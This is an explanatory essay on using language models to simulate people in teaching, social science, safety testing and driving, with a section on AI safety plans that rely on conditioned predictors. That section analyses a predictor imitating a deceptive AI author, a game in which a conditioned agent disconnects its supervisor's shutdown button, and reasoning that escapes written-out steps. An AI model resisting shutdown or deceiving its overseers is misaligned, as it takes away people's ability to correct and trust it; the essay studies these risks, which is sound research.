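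Better control of prompts might narrow the difference between prompting and training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steer Model beyond Assistant* that post-training makes models less likely to leave the role of helpful assistant. Their method compares a model's scores for the next word under the requested role and under its default instructions, then amplifies the difference by an adjustable amount. This should make the output match the model's existing representation of a novice more closely, but it adds no information about real novices. Jiao and colleagues also cite *LLMs are too smart to be average* (Guo, Shi and Li, 2026), which concerns controlling ability during text generation, among their evidence that simulated novices may keep expert reasoning.

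All of these simulated students came from post-trained models. A base model that continues a real student's transcript might make more natural mistakes, because the transcript is evidence about who is writing. To compare the methods fairly, researchers could give the same model the same student's records, either in its prompt or through training, and score it only on questions the student got wrong, because on the others a model can match the student just by knowing the answer.

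## What does this mean for simulating people in social science?

Teachers practise on simulated pupils, and researchers and companies now also use language models in place of people in surveys, psychology experiments and market research, because a thousand simulated answers cost very little. To be useful, a simulation has to reproduce people's average behaviour, the differences between them, their mistakes, and how their behaviour changes with the situation.

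A simulator can match a population's average and still mispredict what people do. Suppose half of a town's residents would pay up to 20 for a concert ticket and the other half up to 60, an average of 40. A simulator in which everyone would pay up to 40 matches that average, but it predicts that everyone buys at a price of 30 and nobody at 50, while in reality half the town buys at either price. A simulator that always calculates correctly would also miss the people who, when single tickets cost 25, take a "special offer" of two for 55 without doing the sum.

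### Base models as mixtures of people

Kang and colleagues think base models are better suited to this work because they contain many speakers. In their account, a base model combines the replies each possible speaker might give, based on that speaker's mood, beliefs and goals, and gives more weight to speakers who better fit the conversation so far, as in the example of the lawyer and the cryptographer. When the conversation reveals little about the speaker, the replies should vary a lot. Post-training tends to reduce this variation because developers want an assistant with one consistent voice, whatever the conversation.

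Their comparison of base and post-trained models used five collections of dialogue: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI systems, enquiries about restaurants and sights in Cambridge, and conversations about planning a trip. Each model wrote eight versions of a person's next message. The table gives the results on Reddit for the larger models.

| Model | Perplexity of human replies | Perplexity of its own replies | Distinct replies out of eight | Similarity to human replies |
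|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 6.2 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 5.1 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 6.4 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.78 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower numbers mean better predictions. The third measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many different meanings the eight replies express. The last, MAUVE, compares all of a model's replies with all the human ones, and a value of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable.

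The post-trained Qwen3 behaves as though it had about three choices per word when it writes and 86 when it reads a real person's reply. The two figures are much closer for the base models, but the figure is still 1.3 to 1.6 times higher for their own replies than for human ones, which suggests that the replies they sample are somewhat too odd. Kang and colleagues had only one human reply per conversation, so the Vendi scores show that base models vary more than post-trained ones, but not that they vary as much as people do.

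In the trip-planning conversations, each person had a private list of wishes. One conversation opened with the assistant asking how the user was. The real user replied that they were fine, and the base model generated a similar reply, but the post-trained model's reply was a request for outdoor seating and somewhere COVID-friendly. Messages from human users contained 0.9 wishes on average, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 2.8 to 6.6 for post-trained models. A company that tested its booking assistant on users simulated by post-trained models would learn little about how well it works for people who don't say what they want.

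The advantage of base models was smaller in the restaurant enquiries. Base models scored between 0.62 and 0.71 on MAUVE there, and two post-trained models did slightly better than their base versions. These conversations are mostly requests and answers, so a single cooperative voice probably does less harm.

Base models sometimes drift off topic or lose track of what the speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and a post-trained model selects the one that best fits the conversation. The selector has to copy its choice word for word, since it would otherwise rewrite the reply in its own style.

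The MAUVE score on restaurant enquiries rose from 0.67 to 0.87 when Mistral's base model proposed candidate replies and the post-trained Qwen3-14B chose among them. The order in which users made requests, gave information and said thank you also came closer to the human pattern than with any single model. But the score fell from 0.71 to 0.40 when Qwen3's base model proposed the candidates, so the method depends heavily on which models are paired. It also reduced variety somewhat, with the number of distinct replies on Reddit falling from 6.2 to 5.4. We would expect this, because always choosing the most fitting candidate works rather like lowering the temperature. It removes absurd replies, but also some unusual ones that a real person might have written.

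### Acting out opinions or stating them

Post-trained models do better when researchers ask them to estimate a group's opinions rather than answer as its members. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call these two methods estimation and emulation. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual member of the group, and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of the group would give each answer.

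They used 59 questions about the economy from a large American survey, each with four possible answers. They compared the results with the answers of all the real respondents and of six groups of them, such as Republicans and Protestants. The table shows the average error, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey.

| Model | Error when stating percentages | Error when acting as individuals |
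|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo-3-32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | not tested |

Post-trained models were much worse at acting as individuals and mostly better at stating percentages. However, giving each of the four answers 25% produces an error of 0.271, so by this measure the base models' simulated respondents were hardly better than guessing with no information. They did better on a second measure, which counts a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller error, scoring 0.42 to 0.46 against 0.58 for equal percentages.

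Both kinds of model also distorted the differences between groups. Base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size, and post-trained models roughly doubled them. The doubling is more misleading in studies of political division.

For forecasting opinion alone, asking a strong post-trained model for the percentages is the best of these options, but it doesn't provide individual respondents who could hold a conversation or take part in an experiment. The survey dates from 2019, while the models learned from text written up to 2024 or 2025, so part of the error may reflect real changes in opinion.

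### From predicting a choice to making one

The largest comparison with human behaviour agrees with Kang and colleagues' results. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured how much probability each model gave to what a participant did next. Post-trained models were nearly always worse at predicting what participants did than their base versions.

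The average effects were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training, but they are growing. For models trained to follow instructions, the gap rose from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Less randomness can't be the whole explanation, because the models' top choice also matched people's less often after post-training. Making a model more certain of the same top choice wouldn't change how often that choice matches.

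Binz and colleagues found that describing the participant barely helped. Adding details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores changed predictions by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. This is unsurprising given Kang and colleagues' account of mixtures, since millions of different people fit any short description. Two runs with the same description may produce a nurse with three children and a nurse with none, and neither is a mistake. To keep the same person, researchers have to add each new detail to the prompt or begin with a long life story.

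Descriptions can also change what a model writes more than what it does. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, gave models 50 characters and had them set priorities for a board game of world conquest. The priorities differed little between characters when the models chose them directly, but differed more when the models first answered a personality questionnaire in character and a fixed formula turned the answers into priorities.

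Post-training can make a model more human-like if it trains the model on human behaviour. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on 160 psychology experiments containing more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and only on the participants' responses, not the instructions. The resulting model assigned a typical probability of 64% to the choices new participants made, compared with 56% for Llama. It also predicted better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

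Centaur's gains carried over to tasks it hadn't seen, including a known experiment rewritten with flying carpets instead of spaceships, a game with three slot machines instead of two, and logic questions from a law school entrance test. In the 2026 study, it improved on new experiments by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, more than the typical loss from ordinary post-training.

All these scores measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice when it can see their earlier ones. But a simulated participant has only its own earlier choices to go on. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) shows that a model can predict well and still simulate badly. In one task, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the odds swap after 50 turns. Suppose a person plays the first machine for 55 turns, notices the change and plays the second for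 the other 45. A model that always predicts the person will repeat their last choice is right 98 times out of 99. Playing by itself, it would never switch machines and would win about 50 times, compared with about 77 for the person.

Centaur had some of this weakness. It predicted choices in the swapping task better than Llama did, but adapted less when it played alone, and in some runs it kept to the first machine until the end. This looks like the latching seen in systems that copy demonstrations. The task is a weaker test of human likeness because the choices to be predicted came from a simple learning formula rather than from people. But on a card-sorting test with human data, Centaur also made far more errors than people when the rule changed.

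The two groups disagree about a third task, where players should explore more if they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues reported that when Centaur played alone, its rewards and exploration were human-like. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't respond to the number of turns, or improve over them, the way people do. Part of the difference may be that the first group compared summary figures for whole runs, while the second looked at choices turn by turn.

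*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating Centaur as a candidate for a general theory of the mind. These concerns matter less for a simulator. As Namazova and colleagues point out, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, and a simulated participant is useful in the same way if its behaviour is realistic.

### Participants who are too accurate

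Simulated people often know too much and calculate too well, as the simulated pupils did. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) proposed Turing Experiments, in which a model plays many participants in a known study and researchers compare the results with the human ones. The models reproduced several classic findings. But on general-knowledge questions, where real people's guesses vary widely, the participants simulated by some of the more advanced models gave inhumanly accurate answers.

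A similar thing happens with decisions. Suppose people can take 30 for certain or an 80% chance of 50. The gamble is worth 40 on average, so someone who always maximises the average takes it. Many people prefer the certain 30. If 60% of the population does, a simulator that always picks the option with the higher average is wrong about most people.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large dataset of human decisions. Whether acting as people or predicting their choices, the models followed expected value more closely than people do. People also expect others to choose more rationally than they do, and the models' assumptions matched those expectations. This would make sense if models learn about decisions largely from people's written explanations, which tend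 to make a choice look more reasoned than it was.

Newer models follow the averages even more closely. According to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 accepted 99% of gambles that were worth more than the certain alternative and 3% of those worth less, while the older GPT-4o mini accepted 83% and 54%. There are no human figures to compare these results with, so they show how consistent the models are but don't measure how far they differ from people.

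Not every error makes models more rational than people, however. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two OpenAI models were more cautious than people in lottery choices. Their answers were further from the human ones in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that some models chose almost mechanically by expected value in a gambling task, but all of them distorted probabilities more than people did. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models become more human-like in tasks about preferences, but often give the rational answer in tasks about beliefs.

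The pattern extends to groups. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models cooperate more than people and form a more uniform society. A simulated village of such agents could manage its shared pasture well under almost any rules, so it would not help us choose between those rules. Centaur offers some hope. In a study based on four economic games, participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial player. Centaur was right about people 64% of the time and about the artificial player only 35% of the time, and the human participants had also been more accurate about people.

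### Why a price rise can seem to increase sales

Even a model with exactly the right average, spread and errors can mispredict the effect of a change. Suppose a shop charges 12 in busy weeks, when 80% of visitors buy, and 8 in quiet weeks, when 40% do. Given only a price of 12, the model correctly predicts that 80% will buy, because a price of 12 means a busy week. The 80% figure doesn't show what would happen if the shop raised its price.

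If half of all weeks are busy, the effect of setting the price to 12 every week is

P(buy | do(price 12)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × P(buy | price 12, quiet week)

and the last term doesn't appear anywhere in the records, since the shop never charged 12 in a quiet week. Suppose it is 30%, and that 90% of visitors would buy at a price of 8 in a busy week. Then 55% would buy at 12 and 65% at 8. The higher price loses a tenth of the visitors, although in the records it goes with twice as many sales. (The do notation marks the difference between setting something and merely seeing it, as with the trader's purchases.)

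Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this problem in practice. They asked GPT-4o mini to act as a customer and offered it 40 supermarket products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. About 1,000 Americans answered the same questions. The people bought less as prices rose, but the simulated customers bought most at mid-range prices and less when the product was cheap.

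To see why, the researchers asked the model to fill in other details of the scene. When the current price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for competing products and a later expiry date. These are reasonable guesses about real shops, but an experiment on prices is supposed to hold those details constant.

Stating those details helps only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused if it cost more, as though nobody had any other reason to prefer one. Adding facts about each customer reduced the errors at first and then increased them. Including a detail in the prompt seems to make the simulated customer consider it, though real shoppers may not.

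Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. "The price is 12" can mean that the price happens to be 12 or that somebody set it to 12, and no model can answer correctly in both cases if the prompt is the same for both. Their revised prompt said that the price was drawn at random and that the customer didn't know this. It lowered errors in every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. However, the revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may come from this switch to estimation, which post-trained models are better at anyway.

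Training on human data helped far more than changing the wording did. The table shows GPT-4o mini's average error in predicting the share of buyers. The training data were survey answers about other types of product.

| Training | Prompt hides the experiment | Prompt explains the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey answers, experiment hidden | 0.134 | 0.128 |
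| Survey answers, experiment explained | 0.130 | 0.113 |

Explaining the experiment mattered more when the researchers mixed in irrelevant records of Amazon purchases. The error then rose to 0.233 when they hid the experiment in both training and testing, but only to 0.120 when they explained it in both.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for people rather than prices. Suppose a company tests two health coaches, one technical and one plain, on simulated users who all start with the same description. A model that reads a technical conversation will tend to write the user as a keen athlete, because athletes are more likely to have such conversations. Suppose the model writes 70% of the technical coach's users as athletes and 30% of the plain coach's, and that athletes rate any coach 8 while others rate any coach 6. The technical coach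 then scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4 and the plain one 6.6, though neither is better. In a real trial, a coin toss decides who gets which coach, so the choice of coach is unrelated to what the user is like.

Lin and colleagues detect this error by asking the simulated users about things that the treatment can't change, such as their race or citizenship, and comparing the answers between the two conditions. In tests with leading survey questions and with book and film recommendations, the answers differed for most models, so the two conditions in effect contained different people. Some of the difference could be chance. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, chance alone would typically make the conditions differ by about 10 percentage points with 30 answers each, and by about 25 with the five answers each used for Gemini 3 Flash.

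To reduce the shift, the researchers added each simulated user's own answers to the description, using the same answers in both conditions. Answers to questions closely related to the topic usually reduced the shift. Adding region, income, education and marital status, the details researchers most often include, at first made it larger in several models.

### Who becomes rich?

A request for "a person who became rich" is outcome conditioning, and the answer describes typical winners, whatever made them rich. Suppose a fifth of people come from wealthy families. One in ten of them becomes rich, compared with one in a hundred of everyone else, and golf makes no difference to anybody's chances. But 80% of people from wealthy families play golf, and only 10% of the others do. By Bayes' rule, 71% of those who become rich come from wealthy families, so the share of golfers among them is

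0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.1 = 60%

In the whole population, 24% play golf. A perfect predictor asked for a rich person will therefore describe a golfer more often than not. To find out whether golf helps people get rich, we would have to compare golfers with non-golfers from the same kind of family. In this example, both groups would be equally likely to be rich.

The same request leaves out the people who tried and failed, as in the lottery ticket example. If we ask a model how founders of billion-dollar companies behaved, its output may well describe people who borrowed heavily and ignored advice, but plenty of founders who went bankrupt did the same.

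### What the defenders propose

Many who study these failures still think simulation is worth pursuing. Gui and Toubia cite a comparison by Hewitt and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to predict the results of experiments in 70 nationally representative American studies. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85. That would be good enough to choose which of twenty messages to test on real people, and Gui and Toubia suggest using simulation for this kind of pilot work.

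It isn't good enough to replace the test, because correlation ignores scale. If three messages really shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 did overestimate the effects, and its errors were large compared with those of human forecasters. Accuracy about individuals doesn't guarantee accuracy about effects either. Gui and Toubia also cite 11 experiments in behavioural economics where simulations predicted individual answers well but reproduced only about half the effects.

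Kang and colleagues argue that critics have mostly tested the wrong kind of model. They think post-training causes four of the five problems that a well-known review lists for simulated people, including bias, flattery and lack of variety. The studies of opinion and of psychology experiments support them on variety and fit. But confounding comes from the records themselves, so a base model that predicted those records perfectly would still predict 80% for the price of 12.

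Kang and colleagues also warn against checking simulations by asking judges which of two replies sounds human. In one such test, judges picked a GPT model over the real person 70% of the time. They would have picked it 50% of the time if the two had been indistinguishable, so they could tell them apart but usually mistook the model for the person. A model that always gives the most human-sounding reply can win every such comparison even if its replies have no variety. Kang and colleagues would instead train a classifier to compare whole sets of real and simulated replies, which would expose the missing variety.

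They also recommend setting the simulation at a later time and asking what the person has just done, instead of asking what the person will do. People often don't do what they say they will do, and a model of human text will reproduce the stated intention.

The most direct check is to run part of every simulated study on people. If a model predicts the effects of twenty messages, researchers could test four of them on a human sample. If the real effects are a third of the predicted ones, researchers could scale down the other sixteen predictions to match. This assumes that the model exaggerates all twenty effects to a similar degree, which is plausible for messages of one kind but much less so for a policy unlike anything in the four tests.

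## What does this mean for safety plans that rely on simulated agents?

Unlike social scientists, who mostly want to simulate ordinary people, some AI safety researchers hope to simulate exceptional ones. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers train a powerful model only to predict, then give it the beginning of a document that would exist only if people had done some valuable work. The model's continuation should contain that work. The paper's main example is research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

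A prompt can specify what a document claims, but not whether the claims are true. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote as though it had a solution.

The plan appeals to its supporters because conditioning favours likely outcomes over extreme ones. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an earlier post about a strategy that the pseudonymous writer Janus devised, gives the example of asking for a lot of paperclips. A predictor would describe somebody buying them from a shop, the most likely way to get them. A system built to maximise paperclips might do something far more drastic.

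Another pseudonymous writer, porby, argues in *Using predictors in corrigible systems* that an ideal predictor has no goal beyond its next forecast. If it tried to stop people from switching it off, the attempt would show up as a bias in its forecasts. However, this argument covers only the model and not the characters it simulates, so an unbiased model predicting a fraudster's next email would still produce a fraudulent email.

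### Who would have written it?

In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from top human players. By 2022, it almost certainly came from a chess engine, so a good predictor asked to continue such a game would imitate an engine. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same problem with research. If someone asks a predictor for work that people are very unlikely to produce, the most likely author may be an AI, possibly one that is trying to deceive its readers.

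Suppose the model gives a probability q to the existence of a deceptive AI that could fake any document. Without such an AI, people would produce the requested result with probability h. Bayes' rule then gives

P(deceptive AI | result) = q / (q + (1 − q) × h)

Nobody knows what q would be, but if it were 0.1%, the risk would depend on the request as follows:

| Chance that people produce the result | Probability that the author is a deceptive AI |
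|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99% |

A model that imitates a malign AI can be dangerous even if it is less capable than that AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. The researcher couldn't match the superintelligence's ability, but their advice would still be untrustworthy.

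Several of the proposed remedies are meant to make an AI author less likely. Developers could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. That makes future AIs less likely, but a deceptive AI that already exists could have faked the evidence of the disaster. Training only on old data lowers q itself, but leaves out everything people have written since.

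Smaller requests also help, as long as each one stands alone. Suppose people have a 1% chance of completing each of two steps, and each request alone carries a 9% risk of a deceptive author. If the prompt for the second step includes the result of the first, the model is conditioned on both successes, which people would achieve only once in 10,000 attempts, and the risk rises to 91%. Risk also accumulates across separate requests. If the risks are independent, eleven requests at 9% each will produce about one deceptive answer on average.

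Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against asking for more than the model can deliver. Developers could order requests from most to least likely, measure the quality of the answers, and stop when the answers no longer improve. The researchers don't expect the plan to work safely for tasks that no conceivable group of people could do, so it could help only during one stage of AI development.

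A separate difficulty is that people react to forecasts. If many investors follow a model's predictions, a forecast that a share will rise or fall can make it do so. Either forecast would then be accurate, so training for accuracy doesn't determine which one the model gives. Developers could ask only about worlds where nobody reads the forecasts. But people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so asking about such a world again raises the probability of a deceptive AI.

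### The shutdown game

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. A system that maximises its score has a reason to resist, because it can't add to its score once it is off. Douglas, who introduced predictor-policy incoherence with Karwowski and others, argued in *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (January 2024) that a conditioned predictor often wouldn't resist.

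The example is a video game in which a supervisor can press a button that ends the game and sets the player's score to zero. The supervisor does this in 1% of games. The player can disconnect the button without giving up a move, so the best policy is to disconnect it immediately.

Suppose that 0.1% of the recorded players disconnected the button at the start, and that every player succeeded unless the supervisor ended the game. Among successful players, the share who disconnected it is

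(0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.99) = 0.101%

An agent conditioned on success therefore leaves the button alone in nearly every game. If the supervisor ended 99% of games, the 0.99 in the formula would become 0.01, and the share would rise to 9%. As in the calculation for the deceptive author, conditioning on success makes a rare action much more common only if success is unlikely without it.

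Conditioning can at most divide an action's probability by the success rate, so if half of all players succeed, the agent disconnects the button no more than 0.2% of the time. If only one in a thousand succeeds, there is no useful limit. Janus regards this as a form of conservatism that weakens as the request becomes less likely, and thinks it could help agents keep to rules such as accepting shutdown. Janus added that reinforcement learning may aim at something similar if it penalises departures from the original model, but agreed with porby that reinforcement learning is more likely to be brittle. In reply, porby liked the framing and said they hadn't noticed the connection with reinforcement learning before.

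Conditioning preserves bad habits as well as good ones, so "conservatism" may be too kind a word for it. Douglas imagines that 99% of recorded players slap a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them. Nearly all the winners slapped it too, so an agent conditioned on winning will do the same.

### When the agent does disconnect the button

Douglas concedes that the example would probably fail if the supervisor had to act twice to end a game. The likely reason is that the agent could see the first action. If the second action always followed unless the player disconnected the button, every player who succeeded after the first action must have disconnected it, even if such players were rare. An agent conditioned on success would therefore disconnect it every time. It would tolerate a small, unannounced risk of shutdown but resist a shutdown it could see coming, which is when corrigibility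 matters most.

The risk also grows with the number of opportunities. If the agent had a 0.1% chance of disconnecting the button on every turn, it would do so in 63% of games with 1,000 turns. Douglas suggests lowering the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 would reduce this to about 0.1% of those games, but a lower temperature can also make the agent play worse, as in the three-cards game.

In the discussion of the post, one commenter objected that people may request scores higher than any in the data. A model that had learned how the button works might work out that such scores are likely only if somebody disconnects it. Douglas replied that a model can "understand" that an action helps and still not take it, because the action was rare to begin with. Whether it takes the action depends on how extreme the request is. Suppose the supervisor has a 1% chance of ending the game on every turn,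 and the request is to survive for a certain number of turns:

| Threat and request | Success without disconnecting | Agents that disconnect after one round | Rounds until at least half disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button ends 1% of games | 99% | 0.1% | 688 |
| 1% risk per turn, 100 turns requested | 37% | 0.3% | 7 |
| Button ends 99% of games | 1% | 9% | 2 |
| 1% risk per turn, 500 turns requested | 0.7% | 13% | 2 |
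| 1% risk per turn, 1,000 turns requested | 0.004% | 96% | 1 |

The last column answers another commenter, who pointed out that retraining the agent on its own successful games would gradually teach it to disconnect the button. When the button ends 1% of games, each round multiplies the odds by only 1/0.99. The odds start at 1 to 999, so it takes

ln(999) / ln(1/0.99) ≈ 687.2

rounds to make them even. That is slow, but repeated conditioning approaches the best policy, and here the best policy is to disconnect the button. Slow retraining therefore only delays the problem, and developers would have to stop before it arrives.

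### Leaving an agent bad at planning

Hubinger and colleagues also consider limiting how much a model can work out internally. To predict a very difficult answer, a model might search through possible programs and run one that causes harm, because training for accuracy doesn't select for safe programs. They suggest keeping a single forward pass (one run through the network, producing a word or part of one) too weak for such a search. The model would do hard work over many written steps, which people or other systems could check.

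This works only if the written steps reflect how the model reaches its answers. The model in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* often got past a planted error without mentioning it, so some of its reasoning evidently happened outside the text.

Predictor-policy incoherence also limits planning, so developers could deliberately leave it in place. An agent trained on random players rarely starts the plan that needs ten diamonds in a row, and a plan to seize power would presumably need more than ten good moves.

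This weakness would be a poor safeguard, however, because it also stops the agent from starting useful plans and does little harm to its play in games without chance. It also fades if the data include enough expert play or if developers retrain the agent on its own successes.

### Do these arguments apply to current models?

The plans above assume a pure predictor, but most models in use are post-trained. Hubinger and colleagues call it the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" that such a model is still a predictor under some condition, such as "this answer is helpful". (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward.) They cite a mathematical result by Korbak and others in support. If training also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, the ideal outcome is

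π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability of an output x, r(x) is the reward for x, and β is the strength of the penalty. This is Bayes' rule with the reward as evidence.

The formula shows that the hypothesis could be true and still offer little protection. Suppose a harmful behaviour has a probability of 0.1% in the base model and earns one more point of reward than the alternative. Its probability rises to 0.27% if β is 1, and to 96% if β is 0.1. The reward also doesn't determine which condition the model ends up with, because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" can earn the same reward.

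Research from 2025 and 2026 gives only indirect evidence. *The Persona Selection Model* partly supports the hypothesis, since Marks, Lindsey and Olah think post-trained models still simulate characters. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also partly support it, having found that reinforcement learning changed a model's top word choice at only about 4% of positions. But Kang and colleagues found that post-trained models were much worse at predicting human replies, and Binz and colleagues found that this loss is growing with newer models. porby had earlier noted that post-training made GPT-4's stated probabilities less accurate on a standard test.

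None of these studies measures whether rare harmful actions stay rare, which the safety argument depends on. One could test this by training a base model with rewards on a task where a rare, forbidden action helps slightly, recording how often the action occurs during training, and comparing that with the formula. Russo's link between basic reinforcement learning and repeated success conditioning suggests that the action would become more common. Reinforcement learning can take a great many steps, though each one changes the model much less than a full round of conditioning does.

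Developers who want to keep a model closer to a predictor can give it explicit labels instead of rewards, as porby recommends. Separate labels for different qualities are safer than a single total, because a model asked for a high total of niceness and correctness may produce a charming answer that is wrong. With two labels, the user can ask for both qualities. Hubinger and colleagues see a similar advantage in the Decision Transformer, because its user can request a moderate score. But the user can just as easily request a score that no player has ever achieved.

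### Test users who are too helpful

Developers also rely on simulated agents to test whether an AI product is safe. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to simulated teenagers in conversations about mental health. *SIM-UT* (2026) tests medical chatbots, including a diabetes and lifestyle coach for people in Kenya, with simulated users who mention emergency symptoms while asking routine questions about diet. Such tests are cheap and put no patient at risk. But in SAFE-Teen, clinicians wrote the cases and judged how realistic the conversations were, and no teenagers checked the replies.

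Bean, Payne and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what the cause might be and what the patient should do. Some participants consulted one of three language models. The rest used any other source they liked, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

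When the models received full descriptions of the problem, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time. When participants described the problem in conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, and the participants ended up naming one in fewer than 35%. People without a language model did better. When simulated users replaced the participants, the scores rose, varied less than the human results, and correlated only weakly with them.

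This may be because people often leave out information the model needs when they start a conversation. Bean and colleagues found this in 16 of the 30 human conversations they read. A simulated user has every symptom in its prompt and can easily list them all. Doctors who reviewed ten conversations for *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) also found that simulated patients occasionally offered their own diagnosis.

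Tests with real users also showed that the models' advice was inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. If every simulated patient worded the symptoms the same way, testers might see only the good answer or only the bad one.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports similar differences outside medicine. It compared 31 language models with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests how well AI agents handle customers' requests. The simulated customers gave more information at the start, complained less when something went wrong, and behaved more alike. The models also often rated the agents more favourably than people did.

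*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that, on the shopping tasks in τ-bench, tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. An agent's success rate also changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A developer therefore can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

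Simulating only average users is a particular problem for safety testing, because serious failures may affect only a few people. Suppose 2% of patients describe their symptoms so vaguely that a chatbot gives them dangerous advice half the time, and it never gives such advice to anyone else. It then gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations, or 10,000 in a million. A test with 1,000 simulated patients who all describe their symptoms clearly will find no failures.

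Testers could simulate 500 vague patients, about 250 of whom would receive dangerous advice, and then multiply that 50% failure rate by the 2% share of patients who are vague. But they need real conversations to find out how common vague patients are and how they write.

### Drivers who seem to know the future

Makers of self-driving cars use models of human drivers for planning as well as testing. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) argues that a car should be able to query a model with "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Its proposed method learns from recorded traffic and predicts one driver's path given the future path of another.

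Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, point out a danger in using such forecasts. Suppose drivers on a roundabout give way to an entering car 70% of the time. Recorded drivers enter in 90% of the cases where the other driver gives way, because they can see that driver slowing down, and in only 1% of the others. Among drivers who entered, the share for whom the other driver gave way is

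(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.01) = 99.5%

A robot car that decides in advance to enter won't get this result. If the other driver decides before seeing the robot move, they still give way only 70% of the time. The forecast risk of a conflict is 0.5%, but the actual risk is 30%. Like the simulated trader, the robot treats its own action as evidence of something that only the original drivers had seen.

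Tang and colleagues simulated a case in which a human-driven car and a robot car each start 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human drives at 8 metres per second, while the robot starts at 5 and accelerates hard. The conditional forecast predicted that the human would always give way and the cars would never collide. In 10,000 simulations of the robot's manoeuvre, the human sometimes didn't give way, or braked much later than forecast.

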